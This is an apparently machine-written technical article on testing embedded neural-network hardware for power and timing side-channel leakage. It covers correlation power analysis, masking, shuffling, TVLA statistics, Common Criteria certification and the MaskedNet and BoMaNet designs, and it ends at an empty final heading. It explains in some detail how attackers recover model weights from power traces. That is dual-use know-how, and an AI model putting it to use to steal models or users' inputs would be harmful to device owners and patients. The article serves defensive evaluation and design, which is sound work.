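# Leakage Testing and Security Certification of Neural Networks on Embedded Devices

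## Background: how a chip leaks, and how smart cards are tested

Leakage testing measures whether physical signals around a chip, such as its power draw or electromagnetic emission, depend on the data inside it. In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against written requirements, and a certification body confirms the result. Both practices developed around smart cards, the bank and identity cards whose chips hold cryptographic keys that the person carrying the card might try to extract. Device makers now put neural networks on chips that potential attackers can also physically access, and engineers have begun to apply the smart-card methods to them.

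### Inference on a small device

Inference is the use of a trained network to produce an answer from an input, such as an image or a sound clip. It can run on very small devices. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical boards with 340 kilobytes to 1 megabyte of working memory and clock speeds of 120 to 216 megahertz, compared with 8 gigabytes and 3.2 gigahertz for a recent phone.

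The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It has one weight for each of its inputs and one further number, the bias, and training fixes all of them. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, write its output as

$$a(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} w_j x_j + b\Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are the inputs, the $w_j$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $\sigma$ the activation function, a simple non-linear function without which a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum. The most popular choice is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

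A simple processor computes the sum one term at a time, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this step multiply-and-accumulate. With inputs 3, 5 and 2 and weights 2, −1 and 4, the running total goes 6, 1, 9. A bias of −4 brings it to 5, and ReLU leaves the 5 unchanged as it passes to the next layer. Each of those totals depends on secret weights and is held briefly in a register on the chip.

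### Why power draw depends on the data

A circuit draws more current when more of its wires and transistors switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers passing through. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early demonstration of weight extraction, relied on a microcontroller's data bus, the parallel wires that carry numbers between memory and processor. A network's weights cross this bus every time the network runs. The chip charges the bus to a fixed level before each transfer, so the power draw varies with the number of ones in the binary value transferred, called its Hamming weight.

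The Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip, is the better predictor when a new value overwrites an old one in a register. In binary, 200 is 11001000, with a Hamming weight of 3, and 55 is 00110111, with a Hamming weight of 5. Overwriting 200 with 55 flips all eight bits.

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation that depends on the data, such as power draw, electromagnetic emission or running time. A trace is a recording of a side channel during one run of the computation, and it consists of many time samples. Some information in a trace is visible to the naked eye. In the power traces in *Leaky Nets* (2021), multiplication, addition and ReLU appear as separate peaks. An attacker can use such patterns to work out which operations a network performs and in what order.

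Recovering the values themselves requires statistics. The standard method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes for neural networks. The attacker lists candidate values for a weight, computes the intermediate results each candidate would produce, converts those results into predicted leakage, and keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the measured traces. Suppose the chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 5, 7 and 10. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 15, 21 and 30, with Hamming weights 2, 4, 3 and 4. If it is 4, the products are 4, 20, 28 and 40, with Hamming weights 1, 2, 3 and 2. If the measured power varies in proportion to 2, 4, 3 and 4, the predictions for 3 correlate with it perfectly, while those for 4 have a correlation of only about 0.43.

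But the guess 6 would fit as well as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are ones. Ciphers are designed to remove such regularities, but multiplication preserves them, which considerably affects how hard a network is to steal.

### What there is to hide, and from whom

The taxonomy in *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that an adversary may want from a deployed network: the parameters (weights and biases), the architecture (the types of layers and how they connect) and users' inputs.

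The developer, who paid for the data and training, owns the weights and architecture, and the natural suspect for stealing them is the customer. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) gives the examples of smart cameras, drones and sensors, which anyone can reach with a probe. Someone who buys such a device can measure it undisturbed for months and can buy a second copy to practise on. The inputs belong to other people, such as patients or passers-by, and the suspect may be whoever services or borrows the device. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who fits an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound scanner to steal its model. The same probe could also be used to spy on patients. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the network's output class can be sensitive when it is a diagnosis.

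How much of a network's weights an attacker needs to recover depends on the attacker's goal. Joud and colleagues distinguish fidelity, where the attacker wants a clone that makes exactly the same predictions as the original, from accuracy, where the attacker only wants a model that performs the task equally well. This distinction doesn't apply to cryptographic keys, because an almost correct key is useless.

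Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured the gap in simulation, giving the attacker an ideal, noise-free signal. CPA broke the standard cipher AES with fewer than ten traces. Recovering exact weights, even from simple networks, could take more than 150,000, partly because rounding in long floating-point sums makes different candidate weights produce identical totals. A working approximation took far fewer traces, 5,000 for a network of eight layers and 20,000 for one of eleven, although 200,000 were not enough for the 21 layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. According to the paper, nobody has yet shown exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions. These figures cover one family of attacks, and attacks improve, so they are better read as a measure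 of how hard theft is now than as a guarantee of security.

### Masking, shuffling and random delay

Chip designers answer CPA either by making the processed values random or by making it hard to find the right moment in the trace.

Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random shares so that no single share depends on the secret. In its Boolean form, the chip draws a fresh random number for every run and combines it with the value by exclusive or (⊕), an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Here is the 8-bit value 200 in two runs:

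```
run 1:  11001000 = 10110101 ⊕ 01111101   (shares 181 and 125)
run 2:  11001000 = 00010110 ⊕ 11011110   (shares 22 and 222)
```

The chip computes on the shares and never on 200 itself. Arithmetic masking does the same with addition, so 200 becomes, say, 230 and 226, which add up to 200 once the sum wraps around at 256. This works well for a neuron's weighted sum, because the weighted sum of a split input equals the sum of the weighted shares, and the chip can process each share on its own. ReLU is harder to mask this way because it needs the sign of the complete value. Designers therefore either convert to Boolean shares for that step, which adds overhead, or use Boolean shares throughout, which adds more. Lee and colleagues report a 37.9-fold increase in energy for an accelerator whose multiply-and-accumulate circuits were masked with three Boolean shares.

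A designer can protect the weights by splitting the inputs, as the first masked accelerator for binary networks did. In CPA, the attacker predicts the products of known inputs and guessed weights. Once the chip has mixed a random number into the input, the attacker no longer knows the value being multiplied and cannot predict the product.

How well masking protects a secret depends on how many samples of a trace the attacker combines. When a secret bit is split into two shares, each share is 1 in half of the runs, whatever the secret is. The average power while the chip handles either share is therefore the same for a secret 0 and a secret 1, so there is no first-order leakage, meaning leakage visible in a single share or time sample. But the two shares are always equal when the secret is 0 and always different when it is 1. An attacker can therefore learn the bit by taking one sample from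 when the chip handles each share and checking whether the two samples tend to be high together. Leakage that appears only when two samples or shares are combined is called second-order leakage. Exploiting it takes more traces because the calculation includes the noise of both samples.

A correct masking algorithm can still leak when it runs on a chip. If the share 125 overwrites the share 181 in a register, the number of bits that flip is the Hamming distance between the shares, which equals the Hamming weight of the secret value, 200. This brings back the first-order leakage that masking was meant to remove, and it is the main reason designers test masked chips by measuring them.

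Shuffling leaves the values alone and changes their order. The products inside a neuron can come in any sequence without affecting the sum, so the chip draws a new sequence for each run:

```
run 1:  w2·x2   w0·x0   w3·x3   w1·x1
run 2:  w1·x1   w3·x3   w0·x0   w2·x2
```

A given time sample now contains the product w0·x0 in only one run out of four, and in the other three it contains unrelated data that acts as noise. The order must stay secret, because an attacker who could read it from the trace could put the samples back in their original order. *Beyond TVLA* (2026), a study of a shuffled network, mentions follow-up work that protects the step generating the order for this reason.

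Random delay stretches the computation by unpredictable amounts:

```
run 1:  wait 3 cycles, multiply, wait 0 cycles, add
run 2:  wait 1 cycle,  multiply, wait 5 cycles, add
```

The same operation then falls at different points in different traces, which blurs their average. Delays also help against attacks on running time. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a design with random delays inside the activation functions, whose duration would otherwise reveal the type of function and something about its input. An attacker can often undo the blurring by realigning the traces. Joud and colleagues note that *CSI Neural Network* handled misaligned traces this way, realigning them for each neuron under attack. With both shuffling and delays, the signal still depends on the data, but an attacker needs more traces to find that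 dependence.

### Two ways of testing a chip

In conformance-style testing, a laboratory records traces under prescribed conditions and computes a prescribed statistic, usually a t-test with a fixed threshold. The chip fails if any part of the trace depends detectably on the data. The laboratory does not try to recover the secret. Engineers at Cryptography Research did much to develop the method. In *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2011) aimed only to check that designers had taken sufficient care over their countermeasures, since no standard test programme could guarantee resistance to every attack. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) said in a conference talk that the method is cheap and quick, requires no specialised knowledge of attacks, and shows the designer where leakage remains when a chip fails.

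In evaluation-style testing, the laboratory acts as the attacker. *CC meets FIPS*, by Basu Roy, Bhasin and colleagues, describes how evaluators try the known attacks, from inspecting single traces to higher-order analyses with various leakage models. They repeat each attack many times to find its success rate, the probability that it returns the correct key. The laboratory grades the outcome, which lets a buyer compare two chips. In a Common Criteria evaluation, it also assigns points for the time, skill and equipment the attack required.

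Testing a chip by attacking it gives a more informative result, but it costs more and depends on the evaluators. The list of attacks keeps growing, and laboratories do not publish the lists they use for high-security chips, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Basu Roy and colleagues also warn that a vulnerable chip can pass if the leakage model is badly chosen. For example, an evaluator who predicts Hamming weights on a chip that leaks Hamming distances may see little correlation and conclude that the chip leaks little.

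Conformance-style testing needs no such model, and different laboratories should reach the same verdict. But it cannot measure how serious a leak is, so a chip may fail because of a signal that no known attack can use to recover a key.

The two methods can disagree sharply when the chip runs a neural network. Lee and colleagues discuss an attack on a commercial edge accelerator that did not fully succeed even on very basic networks. A laboratory that tried to extract a large model from an unprotected chip might well fail and rate the theft as difficult, while the same chip would probably fail a simple leakage test within an hour. I would not call either verdict wrong, because the first rates how hard the model is to steal and the second only records whether the chip leaks.

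### The vocabulary of Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard behind most smart-card certificates. The target of evaluation (TOE) is the exact part of a product that a certificate covers, down to the version number. The developer describes the TOE in a document called the security target, which also lists the assets to be protected, the threats to them and the protections that the developer claims. For common classes of product, including smart-card chips, developers can adopt reusable sets of requirements, called protection profiles, in their security targets.

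An accredited laboratory then checks the product against the claims in its security target. It reports to a scheme, the national or European body that sets the rules, supervises laboratories and issues certificates.

The scope of an evaluation depends on how the developer defines the TOE. For example, a camera chip might contain a neural accelerator, a hardware block for multiply-and-accumulate work, and a root of trust, the part that holds keys and checks the software at start-up. The developer may include only the root of trust in the TOE and list only the keys as assets. The laboratory can then attack the root of trust for months, and the scheme can issue a valid certificate, without anyone having probed the accelerator while it runs a model.

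## How TVLA works, and what changes when the secret is a neural network

Designers who want to show that a protected network does not leak usually use test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), a conformance-style test designed for ciphers. According to *Beyond TVLA*, no other established leakage assessment is in use for neural networks.

Goodwill and colleagues presented the method, then unnamed, on 27 September 2011 at NIAT (2011), a workshop on non-invasive attack testing hosted by the US standards institute NIST. The survey *Test Vector Leakage Assessment Technique of Side-channel Power Information* (Zheng, Yan and Liu, 2023) credits the name to a talk that Cooper and colleagues gave two years later. The talk's abstract, *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) Methodology in Practice* (ICMC, 2013), mentions trials on tens of devices.

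### The procedure

In its best-known form, the test of an AES chip runs as follows.

1. The tester loads one key and prepares two groups of encryptions. Group A encrypts the same fixed input every time, and group B encrypts a new, random-looking input every time.
2. The tester records both groups in one session, mixing them at random. Instruments and chips drift as they warm up, and if group A came first, the drift would look like an effect of the data.
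3. The tester aligns the traces, so that a given time sample always covers the same step of the computation.
4. At every time sample, the tester computes the mean and variance of each group, and from them Welch's t.
5. If |t| exceeds 4.5 anywhere, the tester repeats the comparison on a second, independent set of traces. The chip fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same time sample and with the same sign in both sets.

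Welch's t is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary through chance alone:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's mean at that time sample, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is its number of traces. When the true means are equal and the groups are large, $t$ follows the standard normal distribution almost exactly, so it falls outside ±4.5 with probability of about 6.8 in a million.

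Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on three AES devices. An unprotected smart card failed with a t of 74.9 after four minutes of recording, and an unprotected design on a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) failed with a t of 190 after fifty minutes. A masked design on the same type of board became the first protected chip to pass TVLA in print, with a maximum t of 3.94 after three hours. They could not run the general test on it, which compares fixed and random inputs and which network designers have since adopted, because the device did not allow repeated encryptions of the same data. They instead used specific tests, which sort the traces of varying inputs by one intermediate value, such as a single bit in the middle of the cipher.

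### What a pass means

Suppose the two groups have the same noise, with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by a fraction d of it. With n traces in each group,

$$t \approx \frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n + \sigma^2/n}} = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

A chip passes at a given time sample if this stays below 4.5, meaning the measured d is below 4.5√(2/n). For the 25,000 traces per group in *Beyond TVLA*, the limit is about 0.040, or 4 percent of the noise. For a million traces per group, 40 times as many, the limit is about 0.0064, which is only 6.3 times lower.

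A chip with a true d of 0.03 would typically reach a t of 3.4 with 25,000 traces per group and pass. With 100,000 traces per group, the same chip would typically reach 6.7 and fail. A report that a network passed TVLA is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the number of traces.

The limit is also approximate, because t varies by about 1 from one experiment to the next. With 25,000 traces per group, a chip whose true d is exactly 0.040 passes half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of being detected at its time sample, a difference needs a d of at least about 0.055, or 0.0087 with a million traces per group.

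A pass means that any difference in the means is probably small compared with the noise in the tester's measurements. *Applying TVLA to Public Key Cryptographic Algorithms* (Tunstall and Goodwill, 2016), which extended the method to other ciphers, goes further and describes a pass as a strong indication that no leakage is present. But a comparison of means can miss differences in the spread or shape of the signal, so some researchers use tests that compare whole distributions.

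The noise depends partly on the laboratory. A badly placed probe raises σ, lowers t and makes a pass more likely. To address this, Goodwill (2017) asked vendors to give testers schematics, measuring points and trigger signals in his talk *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*. Rambus' *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) Derived Test Requirements (DTR) with AES* (2015) requires a positive control, in which the laboratory must show before the real test that it can detect values the chip does not protect, such as the input. If it cannot, it has no reason to trust a low t for other values.

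A designer can also raise σ on purpose. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) protect models on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose hardware they could not change. They train several versions of each layer that work equally well but have different weights, and the device picks one at random for each inference. By their analysis, this increases the variance of both groups without changing their means. In a configuration with very different versions, t fell below 4.5 for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. This makes stealing the model harder, but the pass holds only for the number of traces recorded. If the variance quadruples and the difference in means stays the same, four times as many traces bring t back to its old value.

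The number of traces a test needs depends on how many an attacker could collect. Goodwill and colleagues let the tester stop early if the device limits the number of operations per key. A smart camera applies the same weights to every frame, so its owner can keep collecting traces unless the designer adds a similar limit.

### False alarms in long traces

The false-alarm rate of 6.8 in a million applies to one time sample, but the tester computes t at every sample. For a chip with no leakage, the expected number of false alarms is the number of samples multiplied by this rate, so a trace of 10,000 samples gives 10,000 × 0.0000068 = 0.068. Zheng and colleagues give the chance of at least one false alarm as $1-(1-\alpha)^l$, where α is the rate per sample and l is the number of samples. For this trace the chance is 6.6 percent, so about one in fifteen chips with no leakage would cross the threshold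 at some sample.

Network traces are often much longer. *Beyond TVLA* analysed 108,300 samples for a single neuron, which gives 0.74 expected false alarms. The chance of at least one would be 52 percent if the samples were independent, but neighbouring samples tend to be correlated, so the real chance is somewhat lower. One inference of the masked network in *BoMaNet* (2020) spans about 15 million samples, which gives roughly a hundred expected false alarms.

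Repeating the experiment solves most of this problem. The chance that a clean sample crosses 4.5 twice with the same sign is about 2.3 in a hundred billion, so the expected number of false alarms across 15 million samples is only 0.0003. However, splitting 25,000 traces per group into two sets of 12,500 makes the test less sensitive, raising the limit on d from 0.040 to 0.057.

Raising the threshold also reduces the test's sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers divided inputs at random into two groups, so there was no real difference to detect, and repeated the t-test many times on very long traces. The largest |t| was 5.61. Those researchers proposed a threshold of 5, which Zheng and colleagues criticise because it makes the test more likely to miss leaks.

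Second-order tests raise more false alarms because they test pairs of time samples. Rambus' procedure subtracts the mean from the signal at each of the two samples, multiplies the results and applies the t-test to the product, with a threshold of 5. A trace of 10,000 samples contains about 50 million pairs, so even at this higher threshold, one pass over all of them would produce around 29 false alarms on a chip with no leakage. Rambus again requires a second data set, but lets the tester skip pairs that clearly do not involve the protected values.

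### Choosing the two groups for a network

A cipher has one obvious secret, the key, but a network has at least two, the weights and the user's input, so the tester has to decide which of them should differ between the groups of traces.

| Design | Group A | Group B | Secret tested directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versus random inputs | Same weights, one input | Same weights, new input each run | The input |
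| Fixed versus fixed inputs | Same weights, one input | Same weights, another input | The input, for that pair only |
| Fixed versus random weights | One set of weights, varying inputs | New weights each run, varying inputs | The weights |

In both designs, the result depends on the choice of fixed inputs, as the multiplication example used earlier for CPA shows. A secret weight of 3 multiplied by the inputs 1, 5, 7 and 10 gives products with Hamming weights 2, 4, 3 and 4. With fixed inputs 1 and 5, the groups differ by 2 bits, a large signal. With fixed inputs 5 and 10, the groups do not differ, and the chip passes although it leaks every product. If group B instead uses inputs drawn at random from the four, its average Hamming weight is 3.25. A fixed input of 1 then gives a difference of 1.25 bits, and a fixed input of 7 gives only 0.25. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise testers to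 repeat the test with several fixed inputs.

Goodwill and colleagues could pick a good fixed input for AES in advance by searching for one that produces zero bytes at set places in a middle round. A zero byte has no ones, while a random byte has four on average, so that input stands out from the random group. Ciphers mix their data so thoroughly that random inputs give nearly random values everywhere in the middle rounds. Neural networks don't mix their data this thoroughly. If a photograph from each group has the same black corner, the network multiplies every weight for that corner by zero both times, so comparing the two reveals nothing about those weights.

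Evaluators have tested most protected networks with some version of the first design. Kurian and colleagues compare a fixed input with uniformly random ones, and *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) uses one fixed image. This is a sensible test of whether a user's input leaks. It is also relevant to the weights, because CPA matches predicted signals to measured ones across inputs, which cannot work if the signal during a multiplication does not depend on the input.

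*Beyond TVLA* narrows the design to a single weight. It varies only the first of 784 inputs and keeps the other 783 fixed at their values from one test image, so any difference must come from that input, its product with the target weight or a later result that contains the product. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) checked whether the values chosen for the fixed inputs affect a CPA attack on a small network, replacing six inputs fixed at 0.5 with random constants. The attack worked as well as before on the unprotected version, and the countermeasure still stopped it on the protected one.

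But input tests miss some weight leakage. When a weight crosses the data bus, the power draw depends on its Hamming weight, whatever the input is. Both groups use the same weights, so this signal has the same mean in both and cancels out of t. An attacker who has studied an identical chip might still read it. Only a test that changes the weights can detect this leakage.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used such a test in *BarraCUDA*, an attack on the graphics processors in Nvidia's Jetson boards. They compared runs with a fixed weight against runs with random weights, mainly to find out when the chip processes each weight. Rambus' AES requirements include the same kind of test for keys, comparing fixed against random keys while the inputs vary in both groups.

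The tester needs to load new weights for each run, which a finished product may not allow. On a masked chip, the weights must also be loaded as properly random shares, because otherwise the loading itself can cause the chip to fail the test. Rambus sets the same condition for keys.

Specific tests would come closer to a real attack because they sort traces by a value the attacker would try to predict. Rambus treats a failed specific test as directly exploitable leakage, and a failed general test only as a possible problem. But a neural network has too many values to test. The first hidden layer of the image classifier in *Beyond TVLA* has 300 neurons with 784 inputs each, which gives 235,200 products. Testing every bit of every 32-bit product would require more than seven million comparisons.

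### Input and output handling

While a chip loads its input, a fixed input produces a different signal from random ones. The t-test detects that difference even if the signal reveals nothing about the weights. Rambus warns that the test program can also make a chip fail the test just by storing fixed and random inputs at different memory addresses.

AES testers have two ways around this. Goodwill and colleagues compare fixed and random inputs only over the middle third of the encryption, well away from loading and output. Rambus offers a semi-fixed test, in which the tester fixes most of the cipher's internal state in a middle round and runs the cipher backwards to find inputs that produce it. These inputs look random, but the middle of the computation stays nearly constant.

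Neither method carries over easily to neural networks. The first layer's weights are the most exposed because the attacker knows that layer's inputs. The chip also handles the raw inputs there, so a tester who ignores the start of the trace ignores those weights. A tester also cannot simply run a network backwards, because the negative values that ReLU sets to zero are lost. A tester with access to the firmware could start the computation at a hidden layer with chosen values, but that leaves the first layer untested.

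The hardware in *BoMaNet* loads a new pixel every 101 clock cycles during the first layer, and t crosses 4.5 in that phase even with masking switched on. The paper attributes the crossings to the pixels and argues that the weights stay hidden because a fresh random mask covers each result. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* gives the same explanation for its own design. The explanation may well be correct, but it relies on knowledge of the circuit. A weight leak in the same phase would also push t past 4.5, and the t-test could not distinguish it from a pixel leak.

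Comparing fixed with random weights removes the problem at the input, since both groups receive the same kind of inputs, but creates a new one at the output. AES produces random-looking output under any key, but a trained classifier gives quite different answers from one with random weights, so the step that writes the answer can also differ between the groups.

### Architecture cancels out

The network runs the same layers, in the same order and with the same number of neurons, in both groups. The architecture therefore contributes equally to both mean traces, and subtracting one mean from the other removes that contribution. The separate peaks for multiplication, addition and ReLU that *Leaky Nets* found in power traces would add nothing to t.

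A network can thus pass the test while leaking its architecture. Comparing two different architectures would not help much, because they usually take different amounts of time to run and the test would fail at once. Researchers tend to leave architecture leakage out of scope. Kurian and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the model's structure. Horvath and colleagues assume the same and add that an attacker without this knowledge could recover it with published methods. An owner who regards the architecture as a trade secret needs a different kind of test.

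### From a detected difference to a stolen weight

A t-test cannot measure how serious a leak is, partly because t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A small leak can therefore produce a larger t than a big one if it is recorded over enough traces. In the tests by Goodwill and colleagues, the smart card's t of 74.9 came from about 2,900 traces and the FPGA's 190 from about 60,000, going by the recording times and speeds. If both tests split their traces between the two groups in the same proportions, the card's difference relative to its noise was about 1.8 times the FPGA's.

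Even a large difference may not identify a weight. In the multiplication example, weights of 3 and 4 give products with average Hamming weights of 3.25 and 2, so a t-test would separate them easily. But it could not separate 3 from 6, because their products have the same Hamming weights.

Horvath and colleagues had to do far more work to extract weights after the t-test found leakage. The test needed many fewer traces than CPA, and they used its results to choose where to place the probe and which part of the trace to attack. On the older of the two boards, they then spent ten days recording traces and one to two days aligning them, after which each weight took six minutes to extract. Only the attack showed that real weights could be recovered. Bart Stevens and Gary Kenworthy of Rambus recommend that testers follow the same sequence, attempting key extraction after the t-test to find out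 whether the leakage matters in practice.

### A published case: the running time of activation functions

TVLA also works on running times, where each run gives a single number instead of a whole trace. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*. They timed three activation functions on a 32-bit microcontroller running at 7 megahertz: ReLU, sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. They then added a random delay to each computation. They measured 2,000 random inputs per function, with these average times in milliseconds:

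| Function | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0207 | 6.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4485 | 6.72 |
| Tanh | 0.5170 | 6.81 |

For each of the three functions, the t-test compared 5,000 runs of a small image classifier on one fixed input, drawn at random beforehand, with 5,000 runs on random inputs. |t| exceeded 4.5 for all three functions before the countermeasure and stayed below 4.5 afterwards. The paper concludes that the delays hide the timing leakage.

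With n = 5,000, the formula becomes t = 50d, so a pass means the measured difference is less than 9 percent of the standard deviation. The delays made that standard deviation very large. The paper does not report it, but protected times between about 3 and 10 milliseconds suggest a value of 1 to 2 milliseconds. (The paper states a mean delay of 0.6 milliseconds and a standard deviation of about 3, but these cannot be the settings used, because about two in five delays would be negative.) For tanh, the slowest input took 0.08 milliseconds longer than the average before the delays were added. If each timing covers one activation, that input would give an expected t of only 2 to 4 with 5,000 runs per group. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 6,000 to 25,000 runs per group.

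The type of function is easier to recover. Sigmoid took 0.43 milliseconds longer than ReLU without delays and 0.41 longer with them, and tanh took 0.50 longer in both cases. These gaps remain because random delays with the same average slow every function by the same amount on average. Even with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, a t-test between the 2,000 protected times for ReLU and the 2,000 for sigmoid would give about 6.5, well above the threshold. Breier and colleagues did not run that test. Each of their t-tests used the same function in both groups, so it could not detect whether timing reveals the choice of function, which is part of the architecture.

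An attacker would need to time single activations without the experiment's trigger signal, and would need reference times from a similar chip or from other layers of the same network. With both, about a thousand runs per function should be enough to distinguish ReLU from the other two.

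## MaskedNet and BoMaNet: the first masked networks and how they were tested

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) present *MaskedNet*, which they describe as the first neural network hardware with a defence against power analysis. Before adding the defence, they attacked an unprotected version.

The network is binarised, so every weight and every hidden neuron's output is either +1 or −1, which the chip stores as a single bit. Multiplying a pixel by a weight either keeps the pixel or changes its sign. The network recognises handwritten digits in 784-pixel images and has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 2.9 million weights. An FPGA sums each neuron's inputs in an adder tree. The first row of adders combines the signed pixels in pairs, the next row combines those sums in pairs, and so on for ten rows, with registers after each row.

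A register after the second row holds the sum of four signed pixels, so its value depends on four weights, which have 16 possible combinations. For each combination, the attackers simulated how many bits would flip in the register and correlated the result with the measured power. The right combination stood out after about 45,000 traces. The only other combination that correlated was the one with all four signs reversed. An attacker can reuse the same traces for the remaining weights, so stealing a larger model takes more computation but not necessarily more traces.

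The abstract gives a much lower figure of 200 traces, measured on the protected design with its random-number generator switched off, which Dubey and colleagues treat as equivalent to an unprotected design. They attacked it in the adder tree, at a neuron's activation and in the output layer, but do not link the figure to any one of these attacks. It is safer to read 200 as the number of traces needed to exploit a weak point on a quiet laboratory board than as the number needed to recover the whole model.

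### MaskedNet and the sign bit

MaskedNet splits each pixel a into two arithmetic shares, a random number r and the difference a − r. The adder tree sums all the r's, applying the sign of each weight, and then sums all the differences the same way. The two totals add up to the true weighted sum, so no circuit has to process a itself.

MaskedNet's adders leak information through the sign of the numbers they add. A sum of 784 pixels can reach 199,920, so the adders use signed numbers that don't wrap around at 256. If every result did wrap around, a − r would be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever a is. For example, if a pixel is 200 and r is drawn evenly from 0 to 255, a weight of +1 sends the adder tree 200 − r, which is negative in 21 percent of runs, while a weight of −1 sends it r − 200, which is negative in 78 percent. An attacker who knows the pixel could work out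 the weight from how often the sign bit is set.

The designers protected this one bit with hiding, which tries to keep the power draw constant instead of randomizing the data. They built the sign circuit from paired gates, one computing the bit and the other its opposite. Both outputs start each cycle at 0, so exactly one rises whatever the bit is. In practice, the two halves of a pair never draw exactly the same current, so comparing mean traces could distinguish a sign bit of 0 from a 1 after about 40,000 traces.

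The activation function outputs +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one, so the chip has to find the sign of the sum without adding its two shares together. It works through the shares from the lowest bit to the highest, computing only the carries and combining each one with a fresh random bit. The last carry gives the sign, split into two Boolean shares. Further circuits turn these back into arithmetic shares for the next layer.

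In the output layer, the chip checks whether one class's score, a₁ + a₂, is at least as large as another's, b₁ + b₂. It computes a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁ separately and feeds them to the same sign circuit. Each difference mixes shares of two different scores, so neither score appears whole.

According to the abstract, masking increases latency by a factor of 2.8 and area by a factor of 2.3. But the cycle counts in the paper, 3,192 without masking and 7,248 with it, give a latency factor of 2.3. Most of the added latency comes from running the shares through the tree one after the other.

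Dubey and colleagues tested the masked design by attacking it and did not run a t-test. With the random numbers on, first-order CPA failed with 100,000 traces. They then subtracted the mean from the traces and squared the result, which combines the signals of two shares handled at the same moment. This second-order attack on the activation function succeeded with about 3,700 traces. They reasonably present its success as proof that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order test. However, masking raised the number of traces needed for the most efficient attack they report only from 200 to about 3,700. The gap should be wider on a noisier device, because noise hinders second-order attacks more than first-order ones.

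### BoMaNet and the problem of carries

Later the same year, the three engineers published *BoMaNet*, which masks the whole network with Boolean shares, so no part relies on hiding. It runs on a smaller FPGA and uses a single adder, which processes one input at a time. The hidden layers have 1,010 neurons instead of 1,024.

A small lookup table performs the first step, keeping or negating a pixel. It takes the pixel, its negative, the weight and a fresh random bit, and outputs the chosen value already combined with the random bit.

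Next comes the addition. To add two binary digits a and b and an incoming carry c, a circuit computes a sum bit S and an outgoing carry C:

$$S = a \oplus b \oplus c \qquad\qquad C = ab \oplus bc \oplus ca$$

The sum bit is easy to mask because exclusive or works on each share separately. The carry contains products, and a product of two masked bits mixes their shares:

$$ab = (a_0 \oplus a_1)(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$$

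If a circuit added the first two terms directly, it would get a₀b, which equals the secret bit b whenever a₀ is 1. BoMaNet avoids this by using Trichina's AND gate, a known construction that starts with a fresh random bit r and adds the four terms to it one by one. Every intermediate sum contains r, and the two output shares are r and the final sum.

This protection assumes that all electrical signals arrive at once, but they do not. If r arrives late, the circuit briefly holds a₀b without it. This short-lived wrong value, called a glitch, draws power like any other value. The designers therefore put registers inside the gate to synchronize the signals.

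These registers make the adder slow. A 20-digit addition takes 101 clock cycles, five for each digit and one to store the result. Each addition to a neuron's running total must wait for the previous one to finish, which would make the network about 101 times slower. But different neurons do not depend on each other, so the chip works on 101 of them in rotation and completes one addition per cycle. This is why each hidden layer has 1,010 neurons, ten times 101.

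The activation function adds almost no overhead after the adder, because it only inverts the top bit of the sum, which can be done by inverting one of the bit's two shares. To find the winning class, the output layer uses the same masked adder to subtract each score from the highest so far. A masked switch then selects the larger score based on the sign of the result. The chip also keeps the number of the winning class in shares.

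BoMaNet's inference takes 2.94 million cycles instead of 2.85 million, or 3.5 percent more. Its area, counted in the FPGA's lookup tables and one-bit registers, is 5.9 times as large. About two thirds of the extra lookup tables store and switch between the 101 running totals, which saves time but takes up area. Multiplying the time and area ratios gives a combined overhead of about 5.2 for MaskedNet and 6.1 for BoMaNet, so the two designs are closer on this measure than on time or area alone. Replacing the hidden sign bit with full masking therefore raised the combined overhead by less than a fifth.

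### The t-test on BoMaNet

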